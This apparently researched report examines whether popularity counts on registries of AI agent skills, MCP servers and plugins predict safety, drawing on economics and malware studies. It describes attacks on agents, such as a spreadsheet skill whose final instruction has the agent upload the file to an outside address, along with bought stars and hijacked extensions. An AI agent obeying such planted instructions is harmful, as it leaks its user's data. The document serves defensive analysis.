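# Do stars and download counts predict whether an AI agent extension is safe?

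## Agent extensions, popularity counts and the meanings of "safe"

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands, editing files and calling online services on its user's behalf. An agent extension is any third-party add-on that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms or querying a company's database. The common kinds are agent skills, MCP servers and plugins. People find them in registries, which are public catalogues, and many registries show how many stars, downloads or installs each entry has. These counts and an entry's position in search results are popularity signals, because they result from other users' actions. Many users rely on the counts because checking them is much faster than reading the code.

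Whether popular extensions are less likely to be harmful is a separate question from how many people a harmful extension reaches once it is popular. Even if very few of a registry's popular extensions are harmful, those few could account for most of the victims.

### What an extension can touch

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced agent skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts and reference files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses a skill. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user input.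 When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads the rest of SKILL.md. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it from the command line, and the model receives only the script's output, not its code.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol, introduced in November 2024, is a common format, so developers don't have to build a separate connection between every application and every service. A remote server runs on someone else's computer and receives whatever the agent sends it. A local server runs on the user's machine, and Wiz's *Research Briefing* on MCP security equates installing one with running arbitrary code there.

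The word "plugin" has changed meaning. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 ran entirely on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations they declared, and had to go through a review. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Today a plugin is usually a package that the user installs alongside the agent, and it may contain tools, skills, or connections to chat services and model providers.

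An extension on the user's machine generally has the user's own permissions. The agent runs under the user's account, so a skill's script can open any file the user can, including saved access keys, and send the contents anywhere on the internet. However, Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (a walled-off environment) on Anthropic's Claude API but with full local privileges under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unless the user turns on its optional isolation modes.

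The user approves all this once, at installation, and that approval covers every later session and every action the skill may request. It still applies after the skill changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its text. Authors can list the tools a skill is meant to use, but the standard does not require agents to follow the list. Claude Code applies it, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it.

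### The registries and what they count

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can publish there. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page lists downloads, stars and security scan summaries among the data the registry tracks. In spring 2026, a listing could show four counts. For example, Jeff's *Clawhub Skills Stats*, a skill for looking up these counts, had 1 star, 396 downloads, 1 current install and 1 all-time install.

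OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation, as of late 2026, lists several ways to order skills on ClawHub. By default, a program that requests the list gets the most recently updated skills first. It can also request other orders, such as downloads, stars, or a "recommended" mix of engagement and recency. The "trending" order uses installs from the past seven days. Old requests to sort by total installs now sort by downloads instead. In search, the match between query and text counts for most. Popularity adds a small, capped bonus on a logarithmic scale, so a skill whose name fits the query closely can outrank a much more popular one that fits it loosely.

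Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs skills.sh, where the only popularity count is installs. The default leaderboard ranks skills by all-time installs. A "trending" view shows recent growth, and a "hot" view compares the last hour with the same hour a day earlier. Each skill's page also shows verdicts from outside security firms, which skills.sh reduces to pass, warn or fail, according to its *API Reference*. The firms audit a skill only after its first install. Vercel drops skills that fail every audit but tells visitors that it cannot guarantee the security of the rest.

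The largest index of skills is probably skillsmp. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, put it at more than four million skill files and list no security scanner for it. Its star counts appear to belong to whole GitHub repositories. A table of skillsmp listings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, shows 8,576 stars for a single skill, which is for writing data transformations. It is in a subfolder of the repository for Connect, Redpanda's data-streaming product. GitHub users can star a repository but not a folder inside it, so nearly all of those stars were presumably for the product.

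The official catalogue of MCP servers is the MCP Registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) launched as a preview in September 2025. It stores each server's name, the location of its package and how to start it, but not the code itself. It has no stars or download counts of its own. Model Context Protocol calls the registry's data "deliberately unopinionated" and leaves ratings, curation and security scanning to the package registries that hold the code and the downstream sites that copy the entries. To establish where a server comes from, the registry verifies that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. This check does not show what the server does.

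GitHub, which hosts most of the source code for these extensions, runs its own, smaller MCP Registry. At launch, GitHub described the servers there as "sorted by GitHub stars and community activity".

The same word can stand for different actions on different sites, so each count needs a definition by what raises it.

Logged-in users can star a GitHub repository by clicking a button on its page, without installing or running anything. On ClawHub, the equivalent action now creates a "Bookmark", although the count is still named "stars" in the programming interface.

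A download is a transfer of files from a server. Many MCP servers reach users through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that its download figure counts every successful delivery of a package file, including deliveries to automated build machines, mirrors and robots. ClawHub counts more narrowly, adding at most one download a day for each user account or, for anonymous visitors, each internet address.

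An install is a report from a command-line tool that it has finished installing something. ClawHub counts only logged-in users, each once per skill. Uninstalling does not lower the number, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry* page. Skills.sh does not require a login. The tool sends an event, and the site discards repeats within the same hour using a fingerprint derived partly from the user's IP address, according to skills.sh's *Privacy* page. Neither site counts users who turn off reporting.

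A rating is a grade, typically out of five, that users submit and a store averages. Ratings are common in app stores and browser-extension stores but rare for agent extensions. ClawHub accepts "rating" as a sort option, but only as another name for stars. Downstream MCP registries may add ratings. A rating is the only one of these measures that an unhappy user can lower by giving a low grade. A user harmed by a skill can at most withdraw a star.

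### Four meanings of "unsafe"

A malicious extension is one built or altered to harm the person who installs it. The harmful part can be a script or the instructions themselves. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose final step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". This requires no code because the agent uploads the file itself.

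A vulnerable extension has an honest author and a flaw that someone else could exploit. For example, if an MCP server pastes text from a web page into a system command without checking it, whoever writes the page can run commands on the user's machine. The flaw may also be in third-party software that the server depends on, so Red Hat, a software company, advises developers to check those components for known vulnerabilities.

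Exposure is how much an extension could reach or do, whatever its author intended. A skill that manages a company's cloud servers needs credentials for them. Even if its author is honest and the code has no flaws, its exposure is high, because a mistake by the agent or a stolen account could do great damage through it. Automated scanners often flag exposure, since code that reads a password file looks much the same in a backup tool and in a thief's script. Yang and colleagues therefore sort skills by intent as well as harm. They call a skill "malicious" only when it shows evident intent to compromise the user, "suspicious" when the intent is unclear, and "risky" when it is legitimate but its behaviour is potentially harmful.

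Finally, an extension that is safe today can become unsafe later. Its author may turn malicious, sell the project or have the account stolen, and Li and colleagues note that whoever takes over a skill's distribution channel inherits its users and their approval. The popularity counts carry over too. A ClawHub skill keeps its statistics even when its owner renames it, so stars that users gave to one version still appear on the next.

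A popularity signal may predict one of these properties and not another. If moderators removed malicious skills within days, few of those skills would gather many installs, so a high install count would be mild evidence against malice. It would not show whether an honest author had checked the code for flaws. If the most useful skills also need the most access, install counts would rise with exposure. Past installs also can't reflect changes that an attacker makes later.

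### How to read the statistics

Researchers who compare popularity with safety often use a rank correlation. They rank extensions by stars and again by, say, the number of code flaws, and measure how well the two orders agree. The result runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (the same order). Ranks suit these data because a few extensions have enormous counts that would swamp an ordinary average. The usual version is Spearman's coefficient, which for *n* extensions without ties is

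ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an extension's two ranks. Take five extensions that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by stars and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 by flaws, with 1 for the most in each case. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and in this sample more stars go with more flaws.

Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, so a coefficient of 0.1 means about 1%. In a sample of 10,000 extensions, even a coefficient of 0.03 is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it is far too weak to help anyone choose between two extensions.

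A table of invented numbers makes the other measures easier to follow. "Flagged" means an automated scanner labelled the extension dangerous.

| | Extensions | Malicious | Malicious and flagged | Not malicious | Not malicious but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 400 | 8 | 6 | 392 | 98 |
| Obscure | 600 | 24 | 18 | 576 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 32 | 24 | 968 | 170 |

The odds that a popular extension is malicious are 8 to 392, or about 0.020. For an obscure one they are 24 to 576, or about 0.042. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.49, so popular extensions have roughly half the odds of being malicious. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean that popular extensions were more likely to be malicious. Only eight of the popular extensions are malicious, so chance could have produced much of the gap. The 95% confidence interval, a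 range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.22 to 1.10. Because the range includes 1, a sample like this cannot rule out that popularity makes no difference.

Reach, the number of installations affected, requires a separate calculation. If each popular extension has 10,000 users and each obscure one has 100, the 8 popular malicious extensions account for 80,000 installations and the 24 obscure ones for 2,400. Choosing a popular extension halves the odds of picking a malicious one, but about 97% of the affected installations are of popular extensions.

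Sensitivity is the share of malicious extensions that the scanner catches, here 24 of 32, or 75%. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The scanner flagged 194 extensions and 24 of them were malicious, so its precision is 12%. Precision depends heavily on how rare malicious extensions are, because when nearly all extensions are harmless, even a modest false alarm rate produces more wrong warnings than right ones.

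False alarms can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that a researcher has no confirmed cases and uses the scanner's flags instead. The scanner flagged 104 of the 400 popular extensions and 90 of the 600 obscure ones. This gives an odds ratio of 2.0, so the odds of malice look twice as high for popular extensions when they are actually half as high. The scanner caught the same share of malicious extensions in both groups, but it raised false alarms on 25% of the harmless popular ones and 12.5% of the harmless obscure ones. That could easily happen if popular extensions do more and so access more of the files and network addresses that trigger a warning.

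## Why popularity might or might not carry information about safety

A high install count is evidence that an extension is safe if the people who installed it examined it first, or if its author would lose a good reputation by harming them. Both arguments, and the reasons to doubt them, predate agent extensions.

### Many eyes and known names

The best-known version of the first argument comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), which draws on the history of Linux, a free operating system that volunteers built over the internet. It proposes that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Each user runs a program slightly differently, so a larger crowd tries more of the situations in which it could fail. Eventually someone meets a given fault under conditions that make its cause easy to see. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* credits Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, with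 the point that the person who finds a fault need not be the one who fixes it. Torvalds thought that finding faults was harder than fixing them.

Popularity is some evidence of safety when an extension's author is honest, because a widely used MCP server should attract more reports of faults, and its author can act on them. It is weaker evidence that an extension isn't malicious. People notice a bug when something goes wrong, but a skill that summarises a spreadsheet and then uploads it to a stranger still delivers the summary, so thousands of satisfied users could run it without noticing a problem. Many accidental security flaws also cause no visible problem until somebody exploits them.

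Raymond also had in mind people who read source code. Users who don't read it tend to report only surface symptoms and seldom explain how to reproduce the fault. An install count doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Willing testers may also leave. In 1997, Raymond's mail program, fetchmail, had close to 300 people on its tester list, and several asked to be removed because the program worked so well for them. A blogger replied in *Given enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow* (2003) that real projects do not have enough eyeballs, so the argument stays theoretical.

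Reputation is the other reason to expect popular extensions to be safer. A company that publishes dozens of extensions under its own name would put all of them at risk by hiding password-stealing code in one. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, observed that people who return to a market repeatedly can profit from a reputation for honesty, while those who appear rarely, like most job applicants, have little reason to build one. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies this kind of economics to registries of AI agents and tools, and assumes that identities last long enough to build up a history. Attackers on ClawHub didn't need a lasting identity. Li and colleagues report that in early 2026, publishing a skill there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. An attacker who lost an account therefore lost very little.

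When reputation protects users, the install count adds little information beyond the author's name. Well-known companies attract installs because people know them, and they also have the most to lose from publishing an unsafe skill. Installs and safety could therefore be correlated across a whole registry even if they are unrelated among skills by unknown authors.

### What a signal has to cost

Spence mainly studied how employers judge applicants whose ability they cannot observe. Education can separate able workers from less able ones, even if it makes nobody more productive, as long as it costs able workers less. In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs a less able worker *y* and an able worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

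Reaching *y\** therefore raises anyone's wage by 1. It costs a less able worker *y\**, so they won't do it if *y\** is more than 1. It costs an able worker only *y\**/2, so they will do it if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly. If both groups had the same costs, everyone would make the same decision and employers couldn't use education to judge ability.

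Bought stars cost honest and malicious authors about the same, since both can use the same vendors. Prices start around ten cents a star, according to *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026). Earning stars honestly may require building a useful tool and maintaining it for months, but an author who buys them can skip both. Shen and colleagues add that users can react to the price of stars without knowing it. Users who have seen enough poor projects with high star counts have reason to discount stars.

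Spence mentions in a footnote that the cost of a signal may fall as one ability rises but not as another does. Among extensions, a useful skill collects genuine stars more easily than a useless one, so stars could be good evidence of usefulness. But an attacker can copy a useful skill and add one harmful step. The copy does the same job, so its users have the same reason to star it.

Mittal expects a registry without trustworthy signals to become a "market for lemons", a term from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones pay only for average quality. Sellers of good products earn nothing extra and withdraw, which lowers the average, so buyers offer even less. Many extensions are free, so their developers compete for installs instead of money, but the incentive is similar. A developer who pays for a security audit may gain no more installs than one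 who merely claims to be careful.

Mittal's paper is a theoretical argument, mainly about agents that overstate their competence, and contains no new measurements. Its condition for honest claims, that keeping up a false claim must cost more than the claim brings in, also applies to malice. Bought stars don't meet this condition when the stolen data are worth more than the price of the stars.

### What happens to a number that people act on

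According to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The economist Charles Goodhart similarly wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the relationship between a measure and its goal can break down, and star counts are vulnerable to all of them. Two can happen without any interference. The first, regressional Goodhart, affects every imperfect measure. The skills with the most stars got them partly through luck and advertising, so anyone who picks from the top selects for those as well as for quality. In the second, extremal Goodhart, very high values come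 from a different process than ordinary ones. A likely example is the data-transformation skill on skillsmp, whose thousands of stars are for a whole repository.

The causal kind arises when someone raises the number without changing what it stood for. For example, a developer who asks friends for stars raises the count but leaves the code the same. *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of this work, gives the similar example of taking up basketball in the mistaken hope of growing taller.

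Attackers cause the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a metric is unrelated to the attacker's goal across the whole population and becomes related to it only among the cases that other people select using the metric. Nobody would buy stars for a password-stealing extension if users ignored stars. For the same reason, a study that found popular extensions to be safer could become outdated if registries responded by giving popularity more weight.

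### Copying without inspecting

Even if every install is genuine, the total may reflect very little inspection. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private impression, which is right with probability *p*, and can see earlier people's choices but not their impressions. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

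The first person follows their own impression. If the first two people both adopt, the third should adopt too, even with an unfavourable impression, because the two adoptions outweigh it. Others then can't infer the third person's impression from their choice, so the fourth person has no more information than the third had and also adopts. This is an informational cascade. It arises even though each person makes the best use of what they can see, and in the basic model it never ends.

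If the product is bad, the chance that the crowd nevertheless settles on adopting it is

(2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

If each person's impression is right 70% of the time, a large crowd does only slightly better than one person deciding alone: it is wrong about 25% of the time instead of 30%. If people could see each other's impressions as well as their choices, a large crowd would almost always be right. When a cascade starts with the first two users of a skill, 10,000 installs are no better evidence than two.

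Popularity may carry even less information in real registries than in the model. People in the model can see who declined, but an install count doesn't show how many people read a SKILL.md file and decided against installing. The model also gives everyone an impression of their own without effort, whereas reading code takes time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), explains that people who can watch others choose have less incentive to gather information themselves. Every user can reasonably leave the reading to somebody else, so the code may go unread.

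In the 1992 model, a cascade is based on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can reverse everyone's behaviour, however many people have already adopted. One credible security report could therefore stop users from installing a very popular skill, if they see the report first.

### How much bought popularity it takes

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed, shows how these forces combine. A hypothetical registry has 100,000 listings, of which 5% are malicious. Of the benign listings, 5% become popular, but only 1% of the malicious ones do, perhaps because moderators remove most of them early. The registry then has 4,750 popular benign listings and 50 popular malicious ones, so a popular listing has about a 1% chance of being malicious, about a fifth of the average risk.

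Obscurity is much weaker evidence about safety than popularity is. Of the 95,200 listings that are not popular, 4,950 (5.2%) are malicious, which is barely above the registry average.

Now suppose that some attackers buy their way into the popular group and the rest still have their 1% chance of getting there.

| Share of attackers who buy popularity | Popular malicious listings | Popular benign listings | Chance that a popular listing is malicious |
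|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4,750 | 1.0% |
| 1% | about 100 | 4,750 | 2.1% |
| 4% | 248 | 4,750 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 545 | 4,750 | 10.3% |

With 10% of attackers buying, a popular listing is twice as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. The general formula is

P(malicious | popular) = π*m* / (π*m* + (1 − π)*b*),

where π is the share of all listings that are malicious, *m* is the share of malicious listings that are popular, and *b* is the share of benign listings that are popular. Popularity lowers the risk only while *m* is smaller than *b*. If a fraction *f* of attackers buy popularity, *m* is *f* + 0.01(1 − *f*), which reaches 0.05 when *f* is about 4%. This threshold does not depend on π. A registry with very few malicious listings loses the benefit of the signal at the same point as one with many.

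El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the example, popularity is useless at about 4% (the weak form) and misleading above that (the strong form). They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that a gap with occasional very large values makes Goodhart's law more likely to apply. Purchases could easily produce such values, since a vendor can give an unknown skill thousands of stars.

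A stricter definition of "popular" can make popularity a less reliable signal, because fewer benign listings qualify to outnumber the malicious ones with bought counts. If only 1% of benign listings and 0.2% of malicious ones qualify without buying stars or downloads, popularity still cuts the odds of malice to a fifth when nobody buys them. However, it stops helping once 0.8% of attackers buy enough to qualify, and if 10% do, about 35% of popular listings are malicious. This assumes that attackers can afford the higher count and that nobody catches them.

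Honest authors may buy stars too. If 10% of them did so in the original example, alongside 10% of attackers, a popular listing would have a 3.8% chance of being malicious, close to the 5% average. A user would then learn very little from popularity, much as employers learn little from education in Spence's model when it costs everyone the same.

### Safer installs, more victims

These percentages describe the risk of a single install, but total harm also depends on how many people install each extension. In the earlier invented registry of 400 popular and 600 obscure extensions, the popular ones were half as likely to be malicious but had a hundred times as many users each, so they accounted for nearly all the harmful installs.

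The ratio of harmful installs from popular listings to those from obscure ones is the product of three ratios: risk per listing, installs per listing and number of listings. In that registry, it is ½ × 100 × ⅔, or about 33. Obscure listings would account for most harmful installs only if they outnumbered popular ones by more than fifty to one.

Users would still be less safe with obscure extensions here. If the 4 million installs of popular listings had gone to obscure ones instead, at 4% risk, the harmful installs among them would have doubled to 160,000. A person choosing between two skills should consider the risk per install. A registry with limited time for reviews should also consider reach, because checking the 400 popular listings would cover nearly all the harmful installs. Attackers have a strong reason to pay for popularity, because a popular listing in this example has a hundred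 times as many installs as an obscure one, and doing so would raise the risk per install among popular listings.

### From count to rank to installs

On many registries, a higher count moves an extension up the list, so more people see it and install it, which raises the count again. An early lead can therefore grow even if the extension is no better than its rivals.

Suppose two equally good skills have 20 and 10 installs, and whichever is ranked first receives 80% of the next 1,000. Without interference, the leader ends with 820 installs and the other with 210. But if the author of the second skill adds 11 fake installs at the start, it leads by 21 to 20 and ends with 821, while the other ends with 220. The fake installs have brought it 600 extra genuine users. If the registry later finds and deletes all 11, the skill still has 810 installs and stays in first place.

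The strength of this loop depends on how the registry ranks extensions. It is most direct on a leaderboard ordered by all-time installs, such as the default one on skills.sh. ClawHub weakens it in search by capping the popularity bonus. Lists of recent growth prevent an old lead from lasting forever, but an attacker can reach them with a short burst of activity. Li and colleagues describe attackers who inflated download counts and ratings on ClawHub so that malicious skills appeared above legitimate ones.

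According to Shen and colleagues, stars can bring attention to a GitHub repository in three ways. When a user stars a repository, it appears in the news feeds of that user's followers. Stars also improve its chance of reaching GitHub's trending page, and visitors may take the star count as a recommendation. This last effect does not require any ranking, but it is not guaranteed. When Shen and colleagues bought stars for new Python packages, they found no measurable rise in downloads.

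Attention can also help end an attack, since a malicious extension that climbs the rankings may attract security researchers as well as victims, though not necessarily at the same time. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, suggests that some servers are visible enough for people to deploy but not prominent enough for anyone to review. If so, risk might be highest among moderately popular extensions, and a simple comparison of popular and obscure listings could miss this pattern.

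## Evidence from software packages and browser and editor extensions

Researchers have studied harmful software packages and browser extensions for much longer than harmful skills or MCP servers. Most of the evidence comes from npm, PyPI (the Python Package Index, the main registry for Python code) and the Chrome Web Store. Most malicious packages are obscure, but malicious Chrome extensions have generally had more users than harmless ones.

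### Malicious packages

Attackers publish most PyPI malware as new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Many are typosquats, whose names resemble those of well-known packages to catch people who mistype. A new package starts with no downloads and has little time to gain any if moderators remove it quickly. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 2,000 malware reports. Its staff dealt with 66% within four hours and 92% within a day.

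That time is counted from the report, so a package that nobody reports can stay up for years. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting PyPI malware, mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service, stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, and had 37,100 downloads. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published on npm since August 2023.

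*An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) followed attack campaigns on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (Ruby's package registry), using records up to 2023. After moderators removed a package, the attackers usually released much the same code under another name, so the download count restarted at zero. Most of these releases got at most one download, and a minority got between 10 and 40.

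*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), also now a historical source, reports higher figures. 39% of the malicious packages had more than 100 downloads before they were discovered, though mirrors and automated scanners probably accounted for many of those downloads. The package "request" had more than 6 million. Its name is one letter short of "requests", a widely used library, so typing mistakes alone could have made it look popular. The figures are lower again in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), where 219 new malicious packages had 39,420 downloads over three months, or about 180 each.

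Most malicious packages are therefore obscure, but so are most harmless new ones. PyPI gained more than 130,000 projects in 2025. Even if each of the roughly 2,000 malware reports concerned a different new project, only about 1.5% of new projects would have been reported. One prolific attacker can also strongly affect averages per package. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* lists 394,877 new malicious packages for that quarter, largely from a single automated campaign.

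Some older evidence supports the idea that malware is noticed sooner when it has more users. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that, in data from 2015 to 2019, malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days before a public report, with a median of 67. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found that malicious packages with more downloads tended to stay available for fewer days, possibly because more people were using them. However, the most downloaded cases included hijacked packages such as eslint-scope, and the real maintainers of a hijacked package have their own reasons to notice an unexpected release. A fifth of the malicious packages stayed available for more than 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads.

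### Malicious Chrome extensions

The largest comparison of popularity and harm among browser extensions also uses historical data. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) uses daily records of the store from July 2020 to May 2023. It compares 10,426 extensions that Google removed for containing malware with 226,762 that had no known problem. It also examines 15,404 extensions that broke the store's policies and 184 with known vulnerabilities.

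The malicious extensions had 27,000 users on average, compared with 11,000 for the benign ones. A few very popular extensions influence those averages, but the gap was proportionally wider among less popular ones. A quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users, while a quarter of the benign ones had more than 220.

These figures can go into the formula from the previous section, with "popular" meaning more than 5,000 users. The share of malicious extensions that were popular, *m*, was 25%. Across the whole store, 5.6% of extensions had more than 10,000 users and 15.3% had more than 1,000, so the share of benign extensions that were popular, *b*, was probably between those two values. Because *m* was larger than *b*, popularity raised the odds that an extension was malicious, by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.5.

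The labels may exaggerate this because Google decided which extensions counted as malicious, and its staff may look harder at popular ones. Google also reviews extensions before publication, so crude malware may never have reached the store. The sample also contains large families of near-copies, and Google removed 1,041 malicious extensions from a single developer. Still, malicious extensions had time to gain users, since an average of 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal.

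Average ratings did not help distinguish malicious extensions from benign ones. Among extensions with ratings, the median was 5 out of 5 for benign ones and 4.997 for malicious ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest that users may not have known that the extensions were dangerous. A lack of ratings was slightly more informative, since 52% of malicious extensions had none, compared with 32% of benign ones. Google uses the number of ratings and the average to rank extensions, but it does not verify that reviews are authentic.

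The number of special browser permissions an extension requested, such as access to the user's most visited sites, distinguished the groups better than ratings did. The median was four for both malicious and vulnerable extensions, and one for benign extensions.

### Vulnerable packages

Popular packages have more vulnerabilities on record. In *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025) examined 381,993 packages on Packagist, a registry for the web programming language PHP, using data from December 2024. Only 777, about 0.2%, had ever had a reported vulnerability. Those 777 averaged higher than the rest on all six popularity measures, including installs, stars and the number of packages that depended on them.

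The relationship is too weak to help anyone choose a package. Together with the number of releases, the six measures explained about 5% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities. Ruohonen and Ramadan also trained classifiers to identify the vulnerable packages and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable packages and the share of other packages classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The best result was 0.79 with only the number of releases and 0.84 with all six popularity measures added. Adding one combined popularity score instead gave no improvement, with a best result of 0.76. A package with many releases has usually had more time to collect vulnerability reports, which may account for much of the apparent effect of popularity.

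In 2018, Siavvas and colleagues concluded from Java packages that popularity is not a reliable indicator of security. Ruohonen and Ramadan describe the evidence as conflicting, but the weak link they found is compatible with the earlier conclusion.

A vulnerability is reported only if someone finds it. Suppose that a popular package has 10 flaws and researchers find 60% of them, while an obscure package has 30 and they find 5%. The popular package will have 6 reported flaws and the obscure one will have 1 or 2, even though the obscure one has three times as many flaws in total. Popular packages do tend to get more scrutiny. Ruohonen and Ramadan point out that funders have used popularity to decide which open-source projects get money, including for security audits, and that large scanning efforts have used it to select code. Attackers also gain more from a flaw in a popular package. The 381,216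 PHP packages without a reported vulnerability are therefore probably not all free of flaws.

Instead of counting users, one can check how carefully the developers work. OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, looks for up to 18 security practices in a GitHub repository. For example, it checks whether someone reviews changes before they go into the code and whether the project is still active. It scores each practice from 0 to 10, then averages the scores, giving more weight to the practices that matter most for risk.

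Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, found that packages with higher scores for security practices had more reported vulnerabilities, contrary to their expectation. Among 2,422 npm and PyPI packages, each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more vulnerabilities, though the score explained only 4% of the variation. The sample contained only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, which averaged 72 million downloads over a year. The researchers suggested that heavily used packages are tested and attacked more, which leads to more reports.

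Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied the question again using 146,951 npm repositories. This time they counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in dependencies. They also adjusted for downloads, age, size, developer activity and the number of dependencies. After matching similar repositories, they estimated that those with above-median Scorecard scores had about 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities.

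The change in what they counted may explain much of the reversal. A busy, careful project can receive many vulnerability reports and fix every one. Zahan and colleagues found no package with an open vulnerability in the 2022 sample. Zahan and Williams included downloads only as one of the factors they adjusted for, so the later result is evidence for good development practices, not for popularity.

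### Badges, sales and malicious updates

Browsers normally install extension updates automatically, so an attacker who controls a popular extension can reach its existing users without persuading anyone to install anything.

A group known as ShadyPanda began uploading harmless browser extensions in 2018, and some earned "Featured" and "Verified" badges, according to Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked*. In mid-2024, the group began sending out malicious updates. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025) reports more than 4.3 million installations across Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser over the seven-year operation. BGR's *Cyberhackers Just Turned 150 Browser Extensions Into Viruses* attributes over 300,000 infections to updates of five popular extensions, many of which had badges. TweakTown's *'Long con' browser extensions infect 2.3M Chrome and Edge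 users* describes another set of extensions that had positive reviews and a verified badge and turned malicious in the same way.

Stores award these badges themselves, so badges are not popularity signals. Like install counts, though, they reflect earlier versions and not the next one.

Owners can also sell extensions. QuickLens, a tool for searching with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users and had held a Featured badge, according to TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that QuickLens was listed for sale in October 2025, two days after it was published. The listed owner changed on February 1, 2026, and an update on February 17 added malicious code but kept the original function. ShotBird, from the same developer, also had a Featured badge before it changed hands and became harmful.

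Other cases involved extensions for AI chatbots. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes an extension with 600,000 users and a Featured badge that secretly collected people's conversations with chatbots. A similar extension, AI Sidebar, had more than 300,000 installs and a 4.6-star rating when Google removed it. According to SecurityWeek, it later returned to the store, where a clean version came out in late July 2026 and a harmful one about two weeks later.

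These cases show that an extension can have good ratings, many users and a badge and still contain malware. They can't establish whether badged extensions turn harmful more or less often than others, because journalists tend to report striking cases.

### Hijacked packages

An attacker can also take over a package without its owner's consent. Databricks, a data and AI company, examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 through October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. On average, a compromised package therefore had over 1,300 times the exposure of one that was malicious from the start.

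A hijacked package's download count can be much larger than the number of people who received malware, because most of the downloads may be of clean versions. The takeover of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use many different language models, is unusually well documented on this point. In 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy, to obtain a publishing token for LiteLLM. They used the token to publish versions that collected credentials and files from any machine that installed them and sent these to a remote server.

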